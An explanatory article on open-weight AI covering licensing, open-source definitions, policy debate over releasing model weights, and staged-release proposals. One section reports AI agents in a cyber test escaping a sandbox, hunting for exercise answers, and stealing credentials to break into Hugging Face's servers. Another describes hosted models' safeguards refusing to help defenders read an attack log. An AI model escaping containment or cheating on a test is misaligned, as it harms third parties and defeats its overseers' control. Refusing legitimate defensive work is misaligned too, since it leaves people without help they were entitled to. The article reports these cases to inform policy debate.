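# Ethical rules for open-source AI: open release, misuse, and how codes of conduct are written and enforced

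## What open AI projects release and what their rules cover

Most people use artificial intelligence through a company's website or app, and the model runs on computers that the company controls. Some developers also publish the model itself, as files that anyone can download, run on their own machines and alter. People loosely call this open-source AI. The developers range from some of the world's largest companies to groups of volunteers, and their models write text and code, draw pictures or imitate voices. Because anyone can use such a model for harm as well as good, its developers have to decide what to publish and what to ask of its users. When many people build a model together, they also need rules for how they treat one another.

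### Weights, fine-tuning and downloads

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly small amount of code that multiplies them together. The weights start out random. During training, a program feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly so that the prediction would have been better. After an enormous number of these corrections, the weights hold the facts and habits the model has learned.

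Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at two bytes each, they take up about 5.6 terabytes, or about 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a much smaller set of chosen examples. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on its own discharge letters so that it writes in the house style. Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior as well as its knowledge. A model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests is stored in its weights, so more training can strengthen or erode it. Developers also train their own models further. Moonshot AI made K3.1 Pro this way from an earlier model, Kimi K3, as its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains.

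Claude users send text to computers controlled by the US company Anthropic and get text back. Anthropic holds the model's weights and can keep logs, block requests or close accounts. It closed accounts when it found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos described a downloaded model to CBS News as a helper "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with." The user copies the model's files and can run them on a machine without an internet connection.

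The biggest models have to run in a data centre. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, lists 64 or more AI chips in its set-up for running Kimi K3 and concludes that most people who hold such a model cannot run it. They rent it instead from a cloud company that has downloaded the weights. That company can monitor its customers and cut them off, much as Anthropic can. Moonshot, which developed Kimi K3, can do this only with customers of its own service.

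This barrier does not last long, though. The research group Epoch AI found in a 2025 analysis, listed on its *Open-weight models* page, that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of the best AI systems within a year.

### Why nobody can recall a published model

About a month before Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, the US government abruptly withdrew Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models over security concerns, according to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*. A government can do this when a model runs only on computers controlled by its maker or a licensed host. Access can be restored the same way, and newer versions of Fable have since gone on sale.

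A developer cannot shut off a model after publishing its weights. It can delete the files from its own page to stop new downloads there, but existing copies remain, and anyone who has one can post it again. A copy running on a private machine sends nothing back to the developer, so the developer has no logs to review or account to close. It also cannot fix that copy remotely. If testers find a dangerous flaw a month after release, the developer can publish a corrected version, but people who prefer the old one will keep it.

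Altered copies make tracking even harder. People have made more than 170,000 derivatives of Qwen, a family of models published by the Chinese technology company Alibaba, according to Hugging Face figures in 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026). Each derivative has its own name and may behave differently. The OECD's *AI openness* states that once the weights are out, the developer has effectively lost control over how people use them.

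Both sides of the argument over open release accept that loss of control as a technical fact. It appeals to some users because no supplier can take the model away from them or change it while they rely on it.

### Open weights and open source

In ordinary software, "open source" has a fairly settled meaning: people get the human-readable code and may use it, change it and pass it on. AI muddied this, because someone can have every one of a model's weights and still know very little about how its maker produced them. On 28 October 2024 the Open Source Initiative, the body that looks after the software definition, published an Open Source AI Definition to settle the matter. It sets out four freedoms. Anyone must be free to:

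- use the system for any purpose, without asking permission;
- study how it works and inspect its parts;
- modify it for any purpose, including to change its output;
- share it for any purpose, with or without changes.

For people to have those freedoms, the developer has to publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and an account of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. A licence may require people who modify the system to release their version on the same terms. But banning particular uses would contradict "for any purpose", so a project that forbids using its model for surveillance, for example, cannot call the model open source in this sense.

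The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI does not require developers to release their data. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2024), in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, thought this made the definition meaningless, because data is what programs a neural network and is therefore its source code. The Initiative answered that it wanted open-source AI to be possible in fields where developers cannot legally share their data. Meta, by contrast, considered the definition too strict. SiliconANGLE's *OSI clarifies what makes AI systems open-source* (2024) reported that Meta immediately rejected the definition, which its Llama models did not meet.

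An open-weight model is released with its weights but without the other components the definition requires. Nearly everything the press calls open-source AI is open-weight. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of the data that the definition requires. As an example of a fuller release, Mozilla's technology chief points to a Swiss public consortium that published weights, data and training code together.

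Kimi K3.1 Pro also falls short on its licence, because some companies need Moonshot's permission. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a company that sells access to the model and takes in more than 20 million dollars a year has to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot.

The distinction matters more for some purposes than for others. An auditor who suspects that a model learned a prejudice from its training data cannot check without the data or a good description of it. The Open Source Initiative argues that weights alone limit outsiders to "superficial fine-tuning", but the 170,000 Qwen derivatives suggest that people can do a lot with fine-tuning. For misuse, the weights are what matter, because someone who wants a model to write scam letters does not need its training data.

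### Who publishes, who hosts and who leads

Companies publish the strongest open-weight models. The Chinese companies Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai make the Kimi, Qwen and GLM models, and Meta made Llama. In community projects, researchers and volunteers from many institutions share the work. EleutherAI, which began as an online group of volunteers, made the Pythia models for research. BigScience, a large research collaboration, produced the multilingual model BLOOM, and BigCode, a similar collaboration, produced models that write computer code. Community projects tend to be easier to examine. When the Open Source Initiative tested a draft of its definition on existing systems, the makers of Pythia and BLOOM helped with the review. Reviewers had no such help with seven other systems, and the Open Source Initiative's *Initial Report on Definition Validation* describes wide gaps in the information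 they could find.

Hosting platforms store the files that makers release and distribute them to users. Hugging Face is by far the best known, with more than 3 million public models, according to 凤凰网. The chip maker Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy it for 12.93 billion dollars and put Hugging Face's community at more than 18 million people, as Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) reported. Civitai is a smaller site known for image models. Users include students, hospitals, banks, hobbyists who post their own altered versions, and some criminals.

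At the start of December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on an index that puts releases from different years on one scale. Kimi scored 337, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Raschka found that a publicly available closed model had first reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, scored 323, which closed models had reached 177 days earlier.

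Three months is among the lower estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI put the average lag at four months in May 2026, and at six to seven months for cyber skills in October, when Z.ai's GLM-5.3 led the open-weight field. IT之家 reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro came first among open-weight models but thirteenth overall on Agent Arena, a ranking based on real users' sessions with AI agents. These comparisons all exclude any models that closed laboratories have built but not released. Even so, anyone with the hardware can now permanently keep a model about as good as the best on sale earlier in the same year.

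### Kinds of misuse

Misuse here means deliberate harm, not a model's mistakes. In a cyberattack, someone uses a model to search other people's software for flaws and write code to exploit them. Fraudsters use models to fake a relative's voice or write thousands of scam messages that each seem personal. Weapons work means using a model to help with a biological or chemical weapon, a risk the OECD article calls possible but uncertain because the evidence is limited. Sexual abuse imagery includes sexual pictures of children and intimate pictures of real adults who never agreed to them.

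### Three kinds of rule

An open AI project's "ethical framework" may refer to rules about how contributors must behave, what the project will release, or what users may do with what it releases. A project can have strict rules on one of these and none on the others. Some projects also publish an ethical charter, a statement of values meant to guide all three.

In a hypothetical project called Heron, sixty volunteers are building a model that reads text aloud in languages the big companies ignore. The model can also copy a particular person's voice from a short recording.

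Heron's code of conduct, like many others, is adapted from the Contributor Covenant. It applies to people who write code, post in the forum or come to meetings. When a senior engineer keeps mocking a newcomer's accent in the test recordings, she complains, and a committee of three reads the messages and suspends him from the forum and the code repository for three months. The committee could have warned him or banned him permanently instead, but it has no power to stop him from using Heron or copying the public code to start a rival project.

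Rules on release bind the developer and determine which files it publishes, when, after which tests and with what removed. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. It also removed cybersecurity data from the training material. As a result, the published model solves 81% of the problems on one of Moonshot's hacking tests, compared with 90.5% for an unrestricted version, according to Metro Libre. These steps were voluntary. If Moonshot had changed its mind, outsiders without a law or contract to invoke could have done little more than complain.

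Heron's members have voted to hold back the voice-copying part until they can reliably mark its output as artificial. A volunteer who thinks this is too cautious uploads it anyway. The project takes away his upload rights and deletes the file within a day, but by then four hundred people have copies that the project cannot get back.

Developers set rules for users in a licence or in an acceptable use policy, a list of forbidden uses that they publish with the model or write into the licence. The Responsible AI Licenses are a family of licences designed to set such rules. These terms are meant to bind anyone who downloads the model, including people unknown to the project. If someone breaks them, the project can terminate that person's licence, ask a hosting platform to remove an offending derivative, or go to court. A platform can also close the account of anyone who breaks its own terms.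 Before any of this can happen, someone has to notice the violation and find out who committed it.

Heron's licence forbids copying a voice without the speaker's consent. If a swindler downloads the model and phones pensioners in their grandchildren's voices, the code of conduct does not apply to him because he never joined the project. The licence does apply, but Heron does not know who he is, and someone already committing fraud will not worry much about breaching a licence. The licence is easier to enforce against a start-up that sells a voice-copying app built on Heron. The company has a name, an address and investors, so a letter from Heron's lawyer may be enough to make it comply.

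## The case for open release

### The July 2026 statement

On 24 July 2026, eight days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, 25 companies and organisations published a letter asking American policymakers not to restrict open-weight models. Nvidia's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mozilla and Hugging Face among the first signatories. OpenAI was not on that list, but by that evening it was one of 32 signatories, according to News Anyway's *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant* (2026). Google signed the next day. Microsoft, which organised the letter according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), had counted more than 270 signatories by 3 August. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects a ban but favours mandatory safety testing, according to Hindustan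 Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI*.

The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because the developer loses control of the weights, and altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. They think prohibition is the wrong response. They argue that closed models also carry risks, because people can breach or misuse them, and they can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect.

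The signatories ask the government to widen access to computing power for start-ups and researchers, to invest in shared datasets, tools and tests, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also ask it to leave distillation alone. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, and they call it a widely used technique. They want narrow legal and commercial remedies for cases where someone unlawfully extracts value from a closed model.

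Many of them stand to gain. Nvidia could sell more chips if open-weight models spread, as Shepard (2026) noted in Fortune. Meta's free models undercut its closed rivals without hurting its advertising business, the Hindustan Times pointed out. OpenAI has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling its models. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, the computer scientist Yoav Artzi sees good arguments for openness but thinks interests like these largely drive the debate.

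The signatories of the July letter want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict open models. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* similarly argues that powerful open models "should be permitted by default", and that a regulator should restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that no less burdensome measure could reduce. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* goes further and treats government restriction as the greater risk at present.

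For most technologies, a regulator can wait until harm occurs and then order a recall. Nobody can recall released model weights, so a regulator who waits can only stop the next release. A presumption in favor of openness therefore does more harm if it is wrong, and the case for open release depends heavily on how large the benefits are.

### Spreading power and cutting costs

Andy Konwinski co-founded Databricks and Perplexity, which both signed the letter. He accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, but he objects to the usual remedy of concentrating power. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) describes a drift toward a world where "a handful of private companies decide who can work at the frontier" and what research those people may pursue.

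One argument for open release starts from the premise that advanced AI will give great economic and political power to whoever controls it. If every strong model is closed, a few companies have that control, along with any government that can give them orders. Publishing weights gives some of that control to other people. Someone who accepts this argument can still think some weights are too dangerous to publish, but has to count the concentration of power as a drawback of withholding them. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, told MIT Technology Review that preventing such concentration is the clearest argument for open models, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026).

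The technologist Ramez Naam, who draws on family stories of life under an Egyptian dictatorship, calls concentration of power the greatest risk. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) says that competition between several closed companies is already far less risky than a monopoly held by one laboratory, and that open weights reduce the risk further. Since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already compete, the case for open weights has to rest on what open weights add to that competition.

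Open weights also lower prices. The maker of a closed model sets its price, but any cloud company with enough chips can sell access to an open one, so a host that charges much more than its running costs will lose customers. Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, said in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that cheaper models can do many routine tasks for up to 50 times less. The European bank Revolut moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models and reported that its coding costs fell by 90%, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*.

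Only some of those savings come from openness. Some come from using a less capable model for easy work, and closed companies also sell small, cheap models. Makers can also limit competition between hosts. Moonshot, for example, can influence what large resellers charge through its separate agreements with them.

The best-known objection to the argument about power comes from David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West (2024), in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, published in Nature. They examined what a company needs to build and sell a large AI system: the model, data, human labour, software frameworks and computing power. Releasing the model leaves most of these in the same hands. Outsiders can inspect, reuse and build on the model, but they still rent computers from the same few companies, and few can afford the data and chips needed to train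 a rival. Companies that release a model also benefit when outsiders improve it for free. Widder and colleagues concluded that openness by itself does not change the concentration of power in AI. Scott (2026) makes a similar complaint about the July letter: an open-weight release gives the public access to a corporate product but no ownership of it, and workers and affected communities get no say in how the company runs.

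Supporters of open release can accept nearly all of this and still think it matters who holds a copy. Mozilla's technology chief, explaining in Tech Policy Press why Mozilla signed the letter, wrote that for everyone except the makers of proprietary models, value means "the ability and power to shape, audit, and improve" the systems they depend on. A university doesn't need a billion-dollar data centre to alter a model that someone else has trained. If its cloud provider raises prices, the university can move the same weights to another provider, which it cannot do with a model that a single company controls.

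The reply works for models that already exist, where open release weakens a company's hold over its users. Open release does much less to weaken the industry's control over what future models will be like, because training a model of Kimi's size still takes a large company. Since 2024 the strongest open-weight models have come from Chinese companies as well as American ones, which spreads that control among more companies but keeps it within the industry. Amazon, which makes the leading American open-weight model, also rents out the computers on which customers run such models.

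### Independence from a supplier

A customer who rents a model depends on the supplier's prices, rules and survival, and on the supplier's government. When the US government withdrew Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026, its order targeted foreign citizens. According to DataFunTalk's *Testing GLM‑5.2*, it covered users abroad, foreign employees in the United States and even Anthropic's own foreign staff. A foreign company that had built its product on Fable had no remedy, though it had done nothing wrong. The Hindustan Times was considering this sort of event when it argued that open weights keep one government from switching off another country's AI capability overnight.

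Some governments already act on this argument. Ukraine built its national language model on Gemma, an open-weight model from Google. A Ukrainian contributor to a report by the Tony Blair Institute said that "sovereignty means owning the adaptation layer, not paying for a black box". The adaptation layer is what Ukraine adds to the model through its own training. If Google stopped publishing Gemma, Ukraine would still have both the model and its additions.

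A second reason is privacy, since a hospital can fine-tune an open-weight model without sending patients' letters to an outside company. Stanford CRFM, a research centre that studies large AI models, lists this among the main benefits of open models, along with the freedom to adapt them to languages their makers neglected. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, by a blogger who calls himself neutral on the matter, describes open weights as the only way a private user can truly own an AI. He thinks they could make the difference between users being "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs".

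This independence applies only to the copy a user already has, not to later versions. RedMonk (2026), a software industry analyst firm, classes 51% of the 96 models it tracks as open in some way, but it found that companies change their terms between versions. OpenAI eventually opened GPT-2 in 2019, kept GPT-3 closed in 2020 and published open weights again in 2025. Meta released Llama openly but kept its newer Muse Spark closed. It promised to open Muse Spark later but had not done so by September 2026. Moonshot put a more restrictive licence on Kimi K3 than on K2, while Alibaba made its terms less restrictive.

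An organisation that built on Llama can keep using its model, but the model falls further behind newer ones every month. If Meta stays closed, the organisation will have to switch to another maker's weights and redo its fine-tuning. It is still better off than a Fable customer who has been cut off, because it can choose when to switch. The advantage is smaller with very large models. Organisations that rent Kimi K3 from a cloud company depend on that host instead of Moonshot, though they have several hosts to choose from.

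### Outside scrutiny and research

Anyone can study a closed model by sending it questions, but the maker can limit how many they send, close their account or change the model between tests. A researcher who has the weights can repeat a test years later on exactly the same model. She can also record what happens inside the network as it produces an answer, then change some of the values inside it and see how the answer changes.

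The July signatories argue for openness on safety grounds. They write that open-source software showed that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity", because many people look for flaws and the flaws they find get fixed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly suggests that a decentralised ecosystem may help safety because more people can help find and repair flaws in open models. The comparison is with Linux, an operating system that volunteers and companies have examined and patched for decades.

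Weights are harder to examine than code. Programmers write source code for other people to read, and someone who finds the faulty line can usually see why the program fails. Nobody wrote a model's weights or can read them that way, so researchers mostly find flaws by running the model and watching what it does. They can do some of that with a closed model too. Missing training data makes flaws even harder to find, a complaint that the Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) sums up in its title.

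The comparison with Linux is weakest on repair. A contributor to Linux proposes a change of a few lines, the maintainers check it, and users receive it in an update. A model that gives dangerous advice has no faulty line to change, so someone has to train it further and check that the training has not made something else worse. The result is another derivative version, which the original maker can ignore and most holders of the old weights may never hear of. A closed company can correct its model for every customer at once. Brookings, in an article that favours open-weight models, acknowledges that full control gives closed providers a strong incentive to invest in continuous updates.

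The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, rejects the comparison with open-source software. It argues that community review generally makes such software safer, whereas open weights let users remove a model's safeguards with little effort. Mazin Gilbert, who directs the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation, told Cybernews that everyone can see the vulnerabilities in an open model, which allows people to fix them. Gilbert was also talking about whole systems, of which the model is one part. His argument is reasonable for those systems, because the programs that load a model, feed it documents and carry out its commands are ordinary source code that outsiders can read and patch.

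Nobody seems to have measured how often outsiders find a flaw in published weights and get a fix to the people who use them. Until someone does, the comparison with Linux is better evidence that outsiders will examine open models than that the flaws they find will be fixed. Examining models has some value even without a fix. Much of what researchers know about how easily people can retrain a model to accept harmful requests comes from experiments on open weights, and anyone deciding whether to publish the next model needs that knowledge.

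### Arming defenders

People who defend computer systems use the same skills as people who attack them, including finding flaws and understanding malicious code. The July signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and that open weights give more defenders access to such models. Naam calls democratisation "the best tool that we have" for helping defenders secure their own sites. The signatories' favourite example is a break-in from earlier in July.

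OpenAI (2026) describes how its AI agents escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access, during a test of how well its models could attack software. The test used ExploitGym, a set of exercises in finding and exploiting security flaws. OpenAI ran the models as agents, which can write and run programs and act on the results. To measure their full ability, it turned off the safeguards that customers' requests normally pass through. The agents could fetch software only through an internal service called Artifactory, and they got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in it.

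According to OpenAI's later technical report, the agents reached the internet on 8 July and searched for the answers to the exercises. Hugging Face was a likely place to find them. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset. The next day an agent uploaded a specially built dataset that made Hugging Face's servers return private files, including more credentials, when they processed it. The agents then used a second technique to run their own commands on the servers. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to several clusters of machines. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part.

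Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged an intrusion. Staff closed the holes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials, but they still had to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 actions. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first sent the material to closed models through the makers' commercial services. Because the log was full of real attack commands and malicious code, the services' safeguards blocked the requests, unable to distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

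Hugging Face's staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and ran it on the company's own machines. They say AI analysis let them do in hours what would usually take days. According to their technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), open-weight models, particularly GLM-5.2, deciphered most of the encrypted material the agents had left behind. Running the model in-house also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

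Hugging Face published its account of the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate their agents, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its clean-up. OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in on 21 July.

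The case shows that a closed model's safeguards can block a legitimate defender during an emergency, and that an open-weight model was good enough to take over. It also shows that keeping a model closed does not contain it, since the main model behind the attack was one OpenAI had never released. But this is a single, unusual case. Hugging Face had the staff and hardware to run a large model at short notice, which a small clinic or a town council does not. Its business also includes hosting open models, and it signed the July letter eight days after its disclosure. GLM-5.2 helped to reconstruct the attack, but neither company's account suggests that it would have prevented it. The case also does not show how often criminals use the same weights, because the attack came from a closed company's model with its safeguards off.

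Hugging Face advised defenders to choose and test a model that they can run on their own machines before they need it, but added that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". OpenAI responded by admitting Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders wider access to its models' cyber skills. If Anthropic had given Hugging Face similar access before July, Hugging Face might not have needed GLM-5.2 to read the log, though it would still have had to send stolen credentials to an outside company.

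Anthropic had already tried selective access on a larger scale. It gave its Mythos Preview model first to chosen defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, published by Anthropic. So a company can help many defenders without publishing weights. But the company picks the defenders, and those it leaves out get no head start. The head start was also short, because within five months of the Mythos announcement Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, which also has strong cyber skills and which anyone could download. Fasano and colleagues consider that release dangerous but grant that it can benefit defenders too.

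Equally good models may not put attackers and defenders on equal terms. An attacker needs only one unpatched flaw, while defenders have to find the flaws, write the patches and get people to install them. A better model speeds up the first two jobs more than the third. In October 2026 researchers disclosed a run of critical vulnerabilities, including one in PHP, the language behind much of the web. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, took reports of overstretched emergency responders as a sign that the system was working, since more people were now patching. Lambert also expects the steep rise in known vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off. If so, defenders could have some very bad months even if they benefit most from open models in the long run.

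The argument assumes that flaws can be patched. A software company can repair a flaw within days of learning about it, but nobody can protect people from a new pathogen that quickly. Naam said he would reconsider his support for spreading AI widely if he believed that "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk".

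## The case for holding back the most capable models

People who want developers to hold back some models usually accept most of the benefits of openness, but they object to publishing models above a certain level of ability. A developer that publishes weights cannot take them back, monitor how people use them or refuse anyone access. Some abilities also help attackers more than they help defenders, so publishing a model that has them could do lasting harm that its developer would be unable to notice or stop. Supporters of this view therefore want developers to test very capable models before publishing them, and to keep the weights private if the results are bad.

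*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains what this loss of control means for the decision to publish. Z.ai, the maker of GLM, wrote it with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation.

Once a model's weights are published, anyone can use it. Tse and colleagues sort these users by skill, from ordinary people who run ready-made tools to teams with as much money and expertise as a developer. One capable team can strip out a model's safeguards and post the result for less skilled users to download. A developer therefore has to judge a model by the most dangerous version such a team could make. Tse and colleagues conclude that the threshold for unacceptable danger should be lower for open weights. An ability that is tolerable while a company monitors its customers may be too dangerous to publish.

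### Attackers and defenders

The July signatories expect wide access to help defenders, and in cybersecurity they may be right. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites early polling in which experts leaned toward an advantage for attackers, at least in the short term. Zhang also points out that AI tools are still unreliable, so defenders cannot fully trust them in the systems that attackers most want to reach. An attacker can tolerate a tool that often fails. But an attack usually takes several steps, and each one gives defenders a chance to notice it. For this reason, the October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* treated the balance between attackers and defenders as unclear.

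The argument is stronger in biology. Moulange's *Securing the Interface* summarises a paper from the research organisation RAND that identified five asymmetries between attack and defence, four of which favour attackers. A pathogen copies itself, while people have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine. One vial of a dangerous pathogen costs far less than billions of vaccine doses. Attackers can choose from more than 1,500 pathogens that infect humans, while defenders have to prepare for all of them. Attackers can also keep trying until someone catches or deters them.

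The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more tentative, citing one study that suggests attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. Such an advantage would mean that if a language model could help someone make a pathogen, giving the same model to vaccine researchers would not cancel out the danger. It doesn't show that a model can provide that help.

### What waiting is worth

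Irreversibility is a reason to delay a release, unless it is clearly harmless, when the developer is unsure about the harm and could learn more by waiting. Economists call the value of what people learn by putting off an irreversible step "quasi-option value." The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a government deciding whether to clear a forest for farmland. Clearing the forest can't be undone, but a government that waits can still clear it later, once it knows what the forest is worth.

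Suppose a laboratory has finished a model that would bring the public 100 units of benefit if published today. There is a one in ten chance that the model has a dangerous ability nobody has found, in which case publishing it would also cause 600 units of harm. Six months of tests would show whether it does, but the public would lose 20 units of benefit in the meantime.

| Choice | Model is safe (9 in 10) | Model is dangerous (1 in 10) | Average |
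|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 100 | −500 | 40 |
| Wait, test, publish only if safe | 80 | 0 | 72 |
| Wait, learn nothing, publish anyway | 80 | −520 | 20 |

If the laboratory had to publish now or never, it should publish now, because the average result is a gain of 40. Waiting for the tests is better still. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) argues more generally that postponing an irreversible project can be best even when its expected value is positive.

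The tests are worth 52 units, the difference between the last two rows, and the delay loses 20. Tests that caught only half of all dangerous models would be worth 26, barely more than the 20 lost to the delay, and tests that caught fewer than about 38% would not be worth waiting for.

Nobody knows how good the existing tests are. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. In the same month, Anthropic admitted that its extensive testing had not ruled out Claude Opus 4.6 helping moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. If no test can ever show that a model is safe, waiting gains nothing, and the laboratory must either release the model under uncertainty or withhold it permanently.

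The forest example also assumes that information arrives while the forest stands. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this "independent learning", meaning that knowledge comes with time whether or not anyone takes the irreversible step. Model releases only partly fit this assumption, because outside researchers can learn some things about a model only once they have its weights. A laboratory can gain some of that knowledge by giving selected researchers deep access before release.

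Delay can also do harm. Defenders go without a tool they could have used, as Hugging Face's staff found when closed models refused to read their attack log. The Indian Express reported that other security researchers had complained of the same restrictions in Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. If a rival publishes an equally dangerous model during the six months, the harm happens anyway and the laboratory has given up 20 units for nothing. The argument for waiting is therefore much stronger when all the leading developers wait.

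### Amodei's position

Dario Amodei set out Anthropic's version of the case on 27 July 2026, in a post responding to the industry letter. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Amodei thought this would achieve little, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks. He acknowledged that such a ban would protect US AI companies from competition, but said that had never been his goal.

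He worries less about open weights than about an authoritarian government building stronger models than the United States has and using them for military dominance or repression. The most dangerous such model might be one that a government trains in secret and never publishes. To counter this threat, he wants tighter controls on chip exports and action against industrial-scale distillation.

Open weights matter more for his second worry, that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue aims their makers did not intend. To address this, he asks for mandatory tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, but would exempt less capable ones such as those from start-ups and universities. He wants the tests to determine whether open models are riskier and whether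 developers can reduce the risk.

Amodei agrees with much of the July letter, including its points about competition and customers' control. He rejects its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. In biology, for example, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. He argues that defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid vaccines into use.

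A rule that treats open and closed models alike would still restrict open ones more. If a closed model fails a test, its maker can add filters, watch for abuse or limit who may use it, but an open-weight developer has to fix the weights or keep them private. Amodei doesn't say in his post how capable a model must be before it needs testing, or what should happen to one that fails. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, noticed this gap. He wrote that the industry expected open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and that Amodei left readers to draw the obvious conclusion. Amodei can sincerely reject a ban on open weights as a category and still support a rule that would prevent the release of the most capable open-weight models.

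According to Fortune (2026), the investor David Sacks objected that a testing agency would create long queues and handicap the United States against China, which would not adopt the same constraints. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, but he thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons because they threaten it too. If China refuses, American tests would delay Amazon's Ergo but not the Chinese models Kimi and GLM.

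### Release by degrees

Developers can do more than choose between publishing and withholding. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose that a model should become more open as the evidence for its safety improves. They do not number the tiers or set thresholds, but they describe four kinds of access:

- Anyone may download the weights. They expect this to remain appropriate for most models.
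- Only verified researchers may download them, and they must meet security requirements. Medical databases such as UK Biobank already work this way.
- Researchers may experiment with the model in a sandbox, without ever holding the weights.
- Nobody outside the developer gets the model, because no form of release is safe enough.

Evaluators would place a model by testing it against specific threats, such as an attempt to make a chemical weapon. Özcan and colleagues recommend the safety case, which the UK's AI Security Institute uses. A safety case supports a precise claim about safety with stated evidence and a chain of argument. Better ways to trace copies of a model or mark its output could later justify openly releasing a model that is too risky to publish now.

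Government safety institutes would lead in setting thresholds and test methods, working with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons and, in some countries, with security agencies that can supply classified information. At present developers judge their own releases. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan and colleagues describe how, before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI retrained a copy for malicious tasks to see how dangerous the model could become. Within weeks of the release, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

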